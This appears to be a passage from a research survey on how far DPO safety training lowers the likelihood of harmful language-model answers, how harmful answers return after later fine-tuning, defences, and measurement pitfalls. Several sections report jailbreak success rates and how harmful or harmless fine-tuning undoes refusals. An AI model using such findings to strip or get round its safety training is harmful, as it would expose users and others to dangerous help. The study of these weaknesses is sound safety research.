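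Sampling repeatedly from Olmo 3 after each training stage would show whether SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning made rare harmful answers less likely, as well as common ones. None of these studies did this, although all the checkpoints are public. Sampling 10,000 answers per StrongReject request from each of four checkpoints would require about 12.5 million answers. Importance sampling with 500 answers per request would require about 626,000, but it would also need a suitable second model for every checkpoint.

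## Later fine-tuning: how suppressed answers return

Safety training is rarely the last training a model gets. In Olmo 3, unsafe answers became more common when DPO followed SFT. Companies also often fine-tune released models for their own tasks. Qi and colleagues found that a few updates on harmful data can restore most of a chat model's harmful answers. Harmless data can also bring harmful answers back, but the effect varies widely. In some experiments harmless fine-tuning changed almost nothing, and in one it left a model answering two-thirds of harmful requests.

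### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a theoretical reason why safety training should be the first thing that later training undoes. Their argument starts from the fact that a language model that predicts a data set well also compresses it well, because software can use the model to store a text with probability p in about −log₂ p bits.

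Ji and colleagues treat a model as a single compressor for three data sets: a huge one for pretraining (D₁), a small one for alignment (D₂) and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning (D₃). In their analysis, the model's distribution is an average weighted by size:

p = (|D₁| × p₁ + |D₂| × p₂ + |D₃| × p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. Under Ji and colleagues' theorem, when k is very large and the fine-tuning data is much smaller than the alignment data, adding fine-tuning data changes the model's compression of the alignment data about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. For Index-1.9B, which was pretrained on 2.8 trillion tokens, k would be about 56,000 if its preference data held 100,000 pairs of 500 tokens each. Ji and colleagues call this tendency "elasticity" and compare the two data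 sets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The proof assumes that the probabilities of texts follow the same heavy-tailed distribution in every data set, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. A more serious gap may be that the theorem describes a model trained on all three data sets together. Real fine-tuning uses only the new data, so the older data affect the model only through the weights it learned from them.

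The theorem also gives a ratio but little information about absolute amounts. In the proof, the rate of change is proportional to 1/k for the alignment data and 1/k² for the pretraining data. At k = 56,000 both are tiny, so the theorem cannot explain why a model that refused nearly everything starts to comply. The direction of the change is also unclear, because Ji and colleagues define their normalized compression rate as a constant minus the compression rate. A rise should therefore indicate better compression, but they interpret it as worse.

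### Forward and inverse training

The experiments do not depend on the proof. In the first, Ji and colleagues ran SFT on three Llama models, saved three checkpoints along the way, and had each checkpoint answer held-out prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (inverse). Training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons. The table shows the results for the first and third checkpoints on safety data.

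| Model | Inverse loss | Forward loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2845 | 0.2883 | 0.0038 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2464 | 0.2606 | 0.0142 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2277 | 0.2709 | 0.0432 |

This measures the likelihood of answers the checkpoints wrote themselves, not of fixed harmful texts. The two directions also use different texts, so if the earlier checkpoint's answers were more predictable, any model would reach a lower loss on them. All three checkpoints had already been through some SFT, so no comparison involves a return to the pretrained model.

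In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for rebound by training Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They repeated this with safe and unsafe conversations. Models trained on a larger number of positive examples scored better at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower. The decline slowed after the steep initial fall.

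The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model. Ji and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them, and the scores measure behaviour, not likelihood. A larger model may learn any new data in fewer steps, which could explain the effect of size without a pull towards pretraining. The TinyLlama checkpoints are all the same size, so that result is stronger evidence of such a pull, though a better-trained checkpoint might also learn faster.

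Ji and colleagues used DPO only in a supplementary test on film reviews, to reverse earlier SFT. Their experiments therefore don't show how quickly a model loses safety that it learned through DPO.

### Do models move back towards pretraining?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested which direction fine-tuning moves a model. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, and chose the examples by the size of the gradient each one produced. They then measured each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the pretrained model and from the original chat model.

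| Model | Examples chosen | KL from pretrained | KL from chat model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None (before fine-tuning) | Not reported | 0 | 2.1% |
| | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| | Closest to the median | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (before fine-tuning) | Not reported | 0 | 3.2% |
| | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
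| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| | Closest to the median | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

In both models, fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients produced the most harmful answers and left the model closest to its pretrained version, which fits elasticity. But Llama stayed much closer to its chat version than to its pretrained one, even as its harmful answers rose almost fivefold. A model can apparently lose much of its safety after moving only a short way back toward its pretrained state.

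The model's shift back toward the pretrained model's predictions may not be specific to safety. Bach and colleagues found that large gradients came mainly from tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where a chat model's wordy style doesn't match the target answer. Losing that style could by itself cause this shift.

### Harmless fine-tuning after DPO

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, measured how harmless training affects a model made safe with DPO. They trained three released chat models with DPO for two epochs at β = 0.1 on 5,406 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They then fine-tuned both the original models and the versions with added DPO on 20,000 cleaned examples from Alpaca. The table gives the share of StrongReject requests that each model answered harmfully when asked directly, before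 and after the Alpaca training.

| Model | Without added DPO | With added DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.1% → 20.4% | 0.0% → 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% → 1.0% | 1.0% → 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.3% → 1.3% | 0.3% → 1.0% |
| Mean | 2.8% → 7.6% | 0.4% → 3.6% |

Nearly all of the rise in the mean comes from the smallest model. Each figure is based on 312 or 313 answers, so Llama's rise after DPO is only about three more harmful answers, which could be chance.

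Tests with direct requests understate the damage from later fine-tuning. Under a role-play jailbreak, the mean rate rose from 2.7% to 43.6% with DPO and from 41.1% to 73.5% without it. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B with DPO, which had looked almost unaffected, rose from 6.7% to 86.9%, while the rate for Llama reached only 2.9%. Under a second jailbreak, designed to suppress refusals, the mean rose from 1.7% to 14.9% with DPO and from 28.8% to 39.4% without it.

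DPO's advantage over the untreated models mostly survived the Alpaca training. It shrank from 38 to 30 points under the role-play jailbreak and from 27 to 25 under the other jailbreak, and grew from 2.4 to 4.0 points on direct requests. On average, the Alpaca training seems to have weakened refusals in general more than it undid the effect of DPO. These figures are all rates of harmful answers, and Guan and colleagues do not report how the likelihood of the rejected responses changed.

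*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a far larger rebound. After DPO, a Llama 3.1 model gave no harmful answers on HEx-PHI. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 67.0%, and using 5,000 examples raised it only to 67.9%. Qi and colleagues measured 68.6% for the base version of Llama-2-7B on the same benchmark, so harmful answers may have returned almost to their rate before DPO, although the models differ. Much of the difference between this rebound and the one Guan and colleagues found is probably because this DPO run started from a base model, whereas they added DPO to chat models that already refused most requests.

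At the other extreme, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless news classification, and the share of harmful answers hardly changed. It went from 1.6% to 1.3% on StrongReject and from 7.0% to 8.0% on HarmBench.

### What sets the size of the rebound

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the harmfulness of the training data matters less than the behaviour the training replaces. If a model would refuse a harmless prompt because it sounds dangerous, training it on a helpful answer to that prompt teaches it to answer where it used to refuse. It may then also answer requests that really are dangerous.

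Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four data sets. All four used the same 100 harmless answers, but their prompts differed in how likely the model was to refuse them. The researchers measured this likelihood by the model's loss on a fixed refusal sentence, in nats per token, where a lower loss means a more likely refusal. After training, a judge model scored the model's answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

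| Refusal loss before training | Prompts refused before training | Harm score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

The score was 1.00 with the original, ordinary prompts. Each of the four results comes from a single run, but they fall in the order the theory predicts.

Fine-tuning on data that the model initially refused was not always enough to bring back harmful answers. In another experiment, the model initially refused two data sets at almost the same rate (91% and 94%), but the first raised the share of AdvBench requests answered without a refusal phrase to 69%, while the second raised it to only 5%. A superficial regularity in the second data set's prompts triggered the refusals, and the model could learn to ignore it, which left its other refusals intact.

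This account may help explain the uneven results after DPO. Guan and colleagues also tested for needless refusals, using harmless prompts from XSTest. After DPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 69% of them, compared with 9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for Qwen2.5-14B. The Alpaca training cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate to 32%. That model also had by far the largest rebound on direct requests, perhaps because it had more refusals to unlearn. But it is also much smaller than the other two, so the comparison is only suggestive.

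Bach and colleagues' result on gradients suggests the same thing more generally, since a large gradient usually means that the training answer is very different from what the model would have written. In their data, though, the two differed mostly in format.

### The probability of a refusal opening

Two studies examine how fine-tuning affects the first words of refusals, where earlier training had concentrated its changes in Llama 2 Chat and Gemma. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, uses 22 refusal openings to estimate the probability that an answer starts with a refusal. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning lowered this probability from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

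All other openings together can therefore have gained at most about 2.5 nats, the natural log of 0.97/0.08. This is far less than the hundreds of nats that fixed harmful texts lost in Kumar and colleagues' DPO runs, so a model could start answering harmfully again while the particular texts in its preference pairs stayed almost as improbable as DPO had made them.

Wang, Shi and colleagues identified 50 "safety tokens", including "I", "cannot" and the comma, by finding the tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to harmful questions whose probability rose most from the base version to the chat version. When they fine-tuned the chat model on partly harmful data, the average score of these tokens at the first four positions fell sharply. The model's average confidence in them fell along with its safety rate.

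The researchers also changed token scores directly, without training. Raising the scores of all 50 safety tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas raising the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the safety tokens completely increased harmful answers only to 41.5%. So the tokens are enough to produce refusals, but the model can often stay safe without them.

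### Defences during fine-tuning

Wang, Shi and colleagues based a defence on this. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's probabilities for the 50 tokens close to those of a frozen copy of the original chat model, while the probabilities of all other tokens can change freely. The frozen copy becomes less likely to refuse when its input includes a harmful training answer, so they blend in predictions the copy makes without the prompt.

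That last step accounted for most of the reduction in harmful responses. On news classification with a tenth of the data harmful, the harmful rate on HarmBench was 73.0% with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, 69.0% with the penalty restricted to the 50 tokens, and 51.5% with more weight on the more important tokens. Blending in the predictions made without the prompt lowered the rate to 10.5%.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, constrain the likelihood of whole safe answers. An average limit can hide serious failures. If 5% of refusals lose 10 nats each and the rest lose nothing, the average fall is only half a nat. Their chance constraint limits the number of failures instead. With Δ, the change in log-likelihood, measured from the aligned model before fine-tuning, the rule is:

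(share of safe answers with Δ < −0.1 nats) ≤ 5%

At each step, the method computes the ordinary update and checks it against a smooth approximation of this rule. If the update would break the rule, the method changes it only as much as needed to comply.

The table shows the share of harmful answers for both defences. The two sets of rows come from different tests, and half of the training data in Entesari and Fazlyab's runs was harmful, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

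| Defence and task | Model | Before fine-tuning | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tokens, news classification | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 95.0% | 13.5% |
| Safety tokens, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 94.5% | 29.5% |
| Safety tokens, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| Chance constraint, sentiment | Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Chance constraint, sentiment | Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
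| Chance constraint, sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The chance constraint kept harm at its starting level, as intended, but for Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama that level was higher than in the released versions. Entesari and Fazlyab had trained each model on answers labeled safe before fine-tuning, and in these two models that training made harmful answers more common. The constraint can also lower accuracy. Qwen-3.5-4B solved 26.7% of school mathematics problems with it and 63.3% without it.

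Other defences select the training data. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate whether each example would lower the model's preference for "I" over "Sure" as the first word of its answer to a harmful request, and drop the worst examples. They report harmful answers below 6% throughout. In a sequence of four harmless tasks, Bach and colleagues kept only the 20% of examples with gradients closest to the median. Qwen3-4B ended with 6.0% harmful answers, compared with 11.8% for random selection and 16.6% for their baseline.

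Only some of these studies measure likelihoods as well as behaviour. The defence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* kept the probability of a refusal opening between 0.34 and 0.77, recovering 63% to 83% of the probability that undefended training had removed. Wang, Shi and colleagues show that the scores of their safety tokens declined gradually even with their defence. Entesari and Fazlyab constrain likelihood during training but report their results as rates of harmful answers.

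### Does a fast rebound prove suppression?

If harmful responses return after fine-tuning on harmless data, that is good evidence that the model had kept its harmful capabilities, since 100 Alpaca examples don't teach a model how to carry out the requests in HEx-PHI. This fits the finding that DPO left GPT-2's toxic components in place.

But reweighting keeps those capabilities too. Suppose perfect reweighting raises a model's refusals from 30% to 99% of its answers. This multiplies the odds of refusing by 231, which raises the log-odds by 5.4 nats. Later training that lowered the log-odds by the same amount would restore every harmful answer to its old probability. Harmful answers could return just as fast after reweighting as after suppression, so a fast return rules out removal but doesn't show whether the answers were suppressed or reweighted.

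A supplementary experiment by Ji and colleagues further weakens the inference. They reversed the order, training models on negative film reviews first and positive ones afterwards, and found the same elastic pattern. If a fast return proved that the good behaviour was superficial, this result would prove the same about the bad behaviour. Both results fit a pull towards the pretrained model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a small, recent change in the weights is easy to reverse, whatever behaviour it produced.

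Safety training can survive some changes to the weights, however. Bach and colleagues build on earlier work that moved the weights of aligned models in random directions. Harmful answers stayed rare within a region called the "safety basin" and abruptly became common at its edge. Fine-tuning is more dangerous than random movement because it can push the weights in a consistent direction, and Bach and colleagues found that it also shrinks the basin. Wang, Hu and colleagues' 5% result shows that even training against refusals can leave most of a model's safety intact if what the model learns stays narrow.

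A control would help distinguish between these accounts. Researchers could use DPO to teach a model a harmless habit, such as ending each answer with a set phrase, using as many pairs and updates as in the safety training. If fine-tuning on the same Alpaca examples erased the habit as quickly as the safety behavior, the speed would not be evidence of anything specific to safety.

Researchers could test whether DPO suppressed particular texts or reweighted the answers by checking which harmful answers return after later fine-tuning. If it suppressed particular texts, the returning answers should be mostly new, and the rejected responses should stay far below their original likelihood. If it reweighted the answers, the rejected responses should recover along with equally rewarded harmful texts that were not in any preference pair.

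## How measurement choices change the reported drop

Reported drops in the likelihood of rejected answers range from 0.0036 nats in one of Yan and colleagues' Baichuan2 runs to about 120 nats in Ren and Sutherland's main experiment. The first figure is per token and the second covers a whole answer, and the models and data also differed. Studies also differ in which texts they score, which earlier model they use for comparison, and how they judge sampled answers. These choices can change the size of a reported drop and reverse the ranking of two training methods.

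### Whole answers and single tokens

If a harmful answer of 300 tokens loses 45 nats, that exact text becomes about 3 × 10¹⁹ times less likely. The average drop per token is 0.15 nats, which is about a 14% reduction in probability. The total measures how much less often the model will write this exact text, while the per-token average allows comparisons between texts of different lengths. But a 20-token refusal with the same per-token drop loses only 3 nats in total, so a per-token figure is hard to interpret without the lengths.

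The average per-token drop across several answers also depends on how it is calculated. If a 20-token answer loses 20 nats and a 480-token answer loses 24, the mean of their per-token drops is 0.53 nats, while the total drop divided by the total number of tokens is 0.09. The result also depends on which tokens a study counts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts the marker that ends the model's turn if the training scores it. A 3-nat change in that token shifts the average by 0.3 nats in a 10-token refusal but by only 0.01 in a 300-token answer.

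Some developers build the per-token measure into the DPO loss. *Limite 1B* (2026) divides each answer's log-ratio by its length, because otherwise the margin grows with the number of tokens, and sets β to 5. A 45-nat drop over 300 tokens then gives an implicit reward of −0.75, compared with −4.5 in ordinary DPO at β = 0.1. Dividing −0.75 by 5 gives a drop of 0.15 nats, which is the average per token but could be mistaken for the drop over the whole answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also normalizes by length, partly to reduce length bias. However, *SimPO* (2024) reports that length normalization significantly helped DPO only in a setup whose preference data had a strong length bias.

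A per-token average also doesn't show where in the answer the drop occurred. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) try two summaries of a rejected answer's token probabilities. One is the geometric mean, which is e raised to the average log-likelihood per token. The other is the 10th percentile, which is more sensitive to a minority of very improbable tokens. Even the 10th percentile would miss a drop in a single token among 300, so a study has to report the drop at each position to show where it occurred.

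### Averages of logarithms

A request might have ten harmful answers, one with a probability of 0.01 and nine with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) each. The table shows what happens if training lowers the probability of only the nine improbable answers, or of only the more likely one.

| Case | Mean log-likelihood | Total probability of the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −90.5 | 0.01 |
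| The nine improbable answers lose 50 nats each | −135.5 | 0.01 |
| The likely answer loses 50 nats | −95.5 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |

When the nine improbable answers fall, the mean drops by 45 nats, yet the model is as likely as before to give one of the ten answers. When the likely answer falls, the mean drops by only 5 nats, but almost all of the harmful probability disappears. With Δᵢ for the change in answer i's log-likelihood and wᵢ for its share of the total before training, the change in the total is:

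log(total after / total before) = log(sum over i of wᵢ × exp(Δᵢ))

When answers are weighted by their probability, one that is far more likely than the rest has nearly all the weight and determines the result. Averaging the drops in log-probability with the same weights still does not give the drop in total probability. If two equally likely answers lose 50 nats and 0 nats, their weighted average drop is 25 nats, but their total probability only halves, a drop of 0.7 nats.

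A single long answer rarely has a probability near 0.01, but a group of answers that share an opening can. The example therefore applies when training lowers the probability of unusual harmful answers and leaves that of a common kind unchanged. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by the mean log-probability of the chosen responses across the data set, so a few very large drops can outweigh many small rises in their measure too.

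### Harmful texts and harmless controls

Rejected answers from the training pairs are the easiest harmful texts to score, but training directly lowered their likelihood. Harmful answers from another model avoid that problem, but the tested model might never have written them. Relying on a single text is even riskier. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* notes that an earlier method for forecasting worst-case behaviour used the probability of one handcrafted text to stand in for the probability of any harmful answer.

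Measuring the likelihood of harmless texts matters as much as measuring that of harmful ones, because DPO can lower the likelihood of almost any text. Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and tracked chosen, rejected and unrelated responses, with the SFT model as the baseline. They compared several losses, including Cal-DPO, which pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets, and their own Gate-DPO, which does less to lower the likelihood of rejected responses that are already improbable. The table gives changes in log-likelihood. The changes for rejected responses are calculated from the reported margins and chosen likelihoods, except for the plain DPO figure.

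| Training | Rejected | Unrelated | Rejected minus unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −26.4 | −27.6 | +1.2 |
| DPO-Shift | −25.4 | −25.1 | −0.3 |
| IPO | −9.4 | −7.8 | −1.6 |
| Cal-DPO | −6.7 | −3.0 | −3.7 |
| Gate-DPO (geometric mean) | −7.3 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

DPO lowered the likelihood of rejected responses the most, by 26 nats. But the likelihood of unrelated responses fell slightly further, so none of that drop appears to be specific to rejected text. After subtracting the drop in unrelated responses, Gate-DPO had the strongest effect, although its rejected responses fell by less than a third as much as DPO's. The subtraction is only approximate, because longer texts tend to lose more nats in total and the unrelated responses may have differed in length from the rejected ones. Most rejected answers in HH-RLHF's single-turn data are safe, so these results show why a study needs controls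 but don't measure how much likelihood harmful answers lose.

### The starting model and the prompt format

The choice of starting model can turn a reported drop into a rise. When Latif and colleagues tested Olmo 3 Instruct, the unsafe share on SORRY-Bench was 2.0 nats lower after DPO than in the base model, but 0.6 nats higher than after SFT. Only the comparison with the SFT model isolates the effect of DPO. Kumar and colleagues replaced the reference model during training, which causes a similar problem because the last stage's log doesn't include any of the earlier drops.

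The prompt format can also differ between the two models. Chat models expect a template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the answer, while many base models have rarely seen those markers. Here are invented log-likelihoods for one harmful answer:

| Model | Raw text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −150 | −165 |
| Chat model | −160 | −190 |

The drop is 40 nats if each model gets its usual format, 25 if both get the template, and 10 if both get raw text. Using the template for both removes the most obvious confound but gives the base model an unfamiliar input, so it is safer to report all four log-likelihoods, one for each model in each format.

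In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) measured how much prompt formatting affects behaviour. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to make the model comply. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended template and 85% with the Hugging Face version. Without a system message (the instructions that precede the conversation), it succeeded on 47%. On another Llama model, mishandling a single whitespace token lowered the success rate by 28%. The same mistake would distort a likelihood measurement, because a model may assign a very low probability to a first word that lacks its usual preceding space.

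### The judge and its threshold

Using sampled answers avoids the problem of choosing texts but requires deciding which answers are harmful. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) used two judge models to sort the same 35,005 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. Their labels matched on 89.1% of the answers but gave quite different rates of harm.

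| What counts as harmful | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Full or partial compliance | 13.0% | 19.6% |

For identical answers, the highest rate is 3.5 times the lowest, a difference of 1.3 nats. Researchers who changed the judge or threshold between training stages could mistake that difference for an effect of training.

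Using the same judge before and after training helps, but its errors can depend on which model wrote the answers. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million answers and found differences of up to 24% across models, even though all four models derived from Mistral 7B. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of answers raised a judge's miss rate on harmful ones by as much as 24 percentage points. Preference training also changes style. If a judge missed 10% of harmful answers before training and 34% afterwards, a true harmful-answer rate that stayed at 20% would appear to fall from 18% to 13%.

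The accuracy of judge models also depends on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six models as judges on about 350 prompts. The models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.

A judge can give the same text different labels. When Larsen's Claude judge labeled identical texts more than once, its labels differed for 0.44% of pairs of Llama answers and 3.61% of pairs of Qwen answers, probably in part because it ran at its default temperature. Noise on that scale could obscure a harmful probability of 1 in 1,000, so low estimates need repeated judging or human checks.

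A yes-or-no label also ignores how harmful an answer is. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for insults to use on a relative. One model wrote a vague complaint about the economy, which scored 0.04 for toxicity, and another wrote a list of slurs, which scored 0.90. The benchmark's judge counted both as fulfilling the request.

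### Temperature

Sampling software divides the model's token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes unlikely tokens even less likely. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model starts its answer with either a refusal token, with probability 0.99, or a harmful one, with probability 0.01. The harmful token's probability falls to 0.0014 at temperature 0.7 and to about 2 in 10 million at 0.3, and greedy decoding never picks it. Likelihood studies normally use a temperature of 1, so their log-likelihoods describe a different distribution from the one sampled to measure a harmful-answer rate at 0.7.

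For one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0 with the same model. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled 1,024 answers per request from three models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. For every model, the sampled answers were much more toxic on average than the greedily decoded ones.

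A higher sampling temperature does not always increase the measured harm. Fraser and colleagues found more harmful answers at temperature 0.7 than at 0 in their Llama models and no clear difference in their Mistral models. In Larsen's tests, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, possibly because the answers became less coherent. Latif and colleagues found similar rates with greedy and sampled answers from Olmo 3. The safest choice is to report results at temperature 1, where sampling matches the model's likelihoods, and at the settings users will have.

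### What zero harmful answers can prove

With Q again standing for a request's total harmful probability, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n draws is (1 − Q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on Q at 95% confidence:

Q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Draws without a harmful answer | Upper limit on Q |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

At the limit for 10,000 draws, the model would give about 300 harmful answers per million requests. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which raises the limit to 3.7 in 10,000.) If Q was 0.5 before training, 10,000 clean answers show that it dropped by at least 7.4 nats, but not whether the true drop was 8 nats or 40.

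Nazeri and colleagues also compute lower limits on the probability of a harmful answer by searching the tree of possible answers for harmful branches. In one test, they asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive, restricted it to its ten most likely tokens at each step, and counted an answer as harmful if it named certain chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1.0, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 5.2%. The search gave a lower limit of 4 in 10 million. The two limits are almost 12 nats apart, but the search rules out a probability of zero, which is impossible using only samples without a harmful answer.

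The number of requests also limits precision. Beyer and colleagues point out that 75 successful attacks in 150 attempts give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate, and that some published evaluations use only 40 or 50 requests.

### Repeated evaluations and training runs

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on harmless instructions and tested them on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench. When they ran the same test five times on the same model at temperature 0.7, the results varied enough that a researcher could draw different conclusions from different runs. The results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

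They then repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. The experiment used SFT, so preference training might vary more or less. But a 9-point gap between two DPO methods, with one run of each, would be weak evidence that either is safer. Likelihoods can also vary widely between runs, as they did for Llama in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

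Larsen found that the label changed at least once across 20 combinations of temperature and seed for 18% to 28% of 876 harmful requests, depending on the model. Even with greedy decoding, five runs gave identical text for only 73.4% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 17.6% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, probably because of tiny rounding differences on the graphics processors.

A single answer from Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority label 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends drawing more answers per request at higher temperatures and using the majority label. This makes a benchmark score more stable but hides rare failures, because a request that gets one harmful answer in 20 still counts as refused.

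### A combined measurement

To measure how much preference optimization lowers the likelihood of harmful answers, researchers could save a copy of the model after each stage of training (pretraining, SFT and preference training) and run the same tests on all three. They would need a few hundred harmful requests, including some that were not in the training data.

| Measurement | What it could rule out |
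|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of fixed harmful answers from the training pairs, other models, people and the model itself before training | A drop limited to the training texts or to one source's style |
| Log-likelihood of paraphrases of the rejected answers | A drop limited to exact wording |
| Log-likelihood of harmless texts of equal length, including refusals | A general drop that has nothing to do with harm |
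| Drop at each token position | A drop confined to the opening words or a few other tokens |
| Sampled estimate of the total harmful probability | A shift of probability to harmful answers that nobody listed |
| All of these at every training stage | Credit to preference training for a drop that SFT caused |
| Several training seeds and repeated evaluations | A difference due to chance |

The drop at each position is more informative here than per-token KL, which barely changes when already improbable tokens become even less likely. Training margins cannot replace the sampled estimate, as Menezes and colleagues found with Manacá.

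Scoring fixed texts takes much less compute than sampling answers. With 300 requests, 20 texts per request and three versions of the model, scoring takes 18,000 passes through the network. Drawing 10,000 answers to each request from each version requires generating 9 million full answers, although importance sampling could reduce that number.

Several published protocols contain parts of this design. Mouiche and Bahi include unrelated responses and an SFT baseline, but train on general dialogue and do not measure harmful output. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) applies Ren and Sutherland's method to programming, tracking variants of 500 training examples through SFT and DPO. DPO made all the tracked responses less likely, with the largest drops for the rejected code and its variants. Scholten and colleagues include the sampling, with confidence limits, but test only finished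 models.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers multilingual safety training, reports harmful-answer rates by training stage with 95% intervals. After safety SFT and DPO, one model's rates ranged from 0.2% (interval 0.0% to 0.6%) to 3.0% (0.6% to 5.9%), depending on the test set and languages. The preference pairs for harmful requests came only from requests where the model had produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer, so the rejected responses were labeled harmful.

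Kumar and colleagues' experiment is the closest match for safety training because it reports both how much the likelihood of held-out harmful answers drops at each position and how often the models produce harmful output. It lacks a control for harmless text, but scoring harmless texts of equal length on the same models would provide one without further training.
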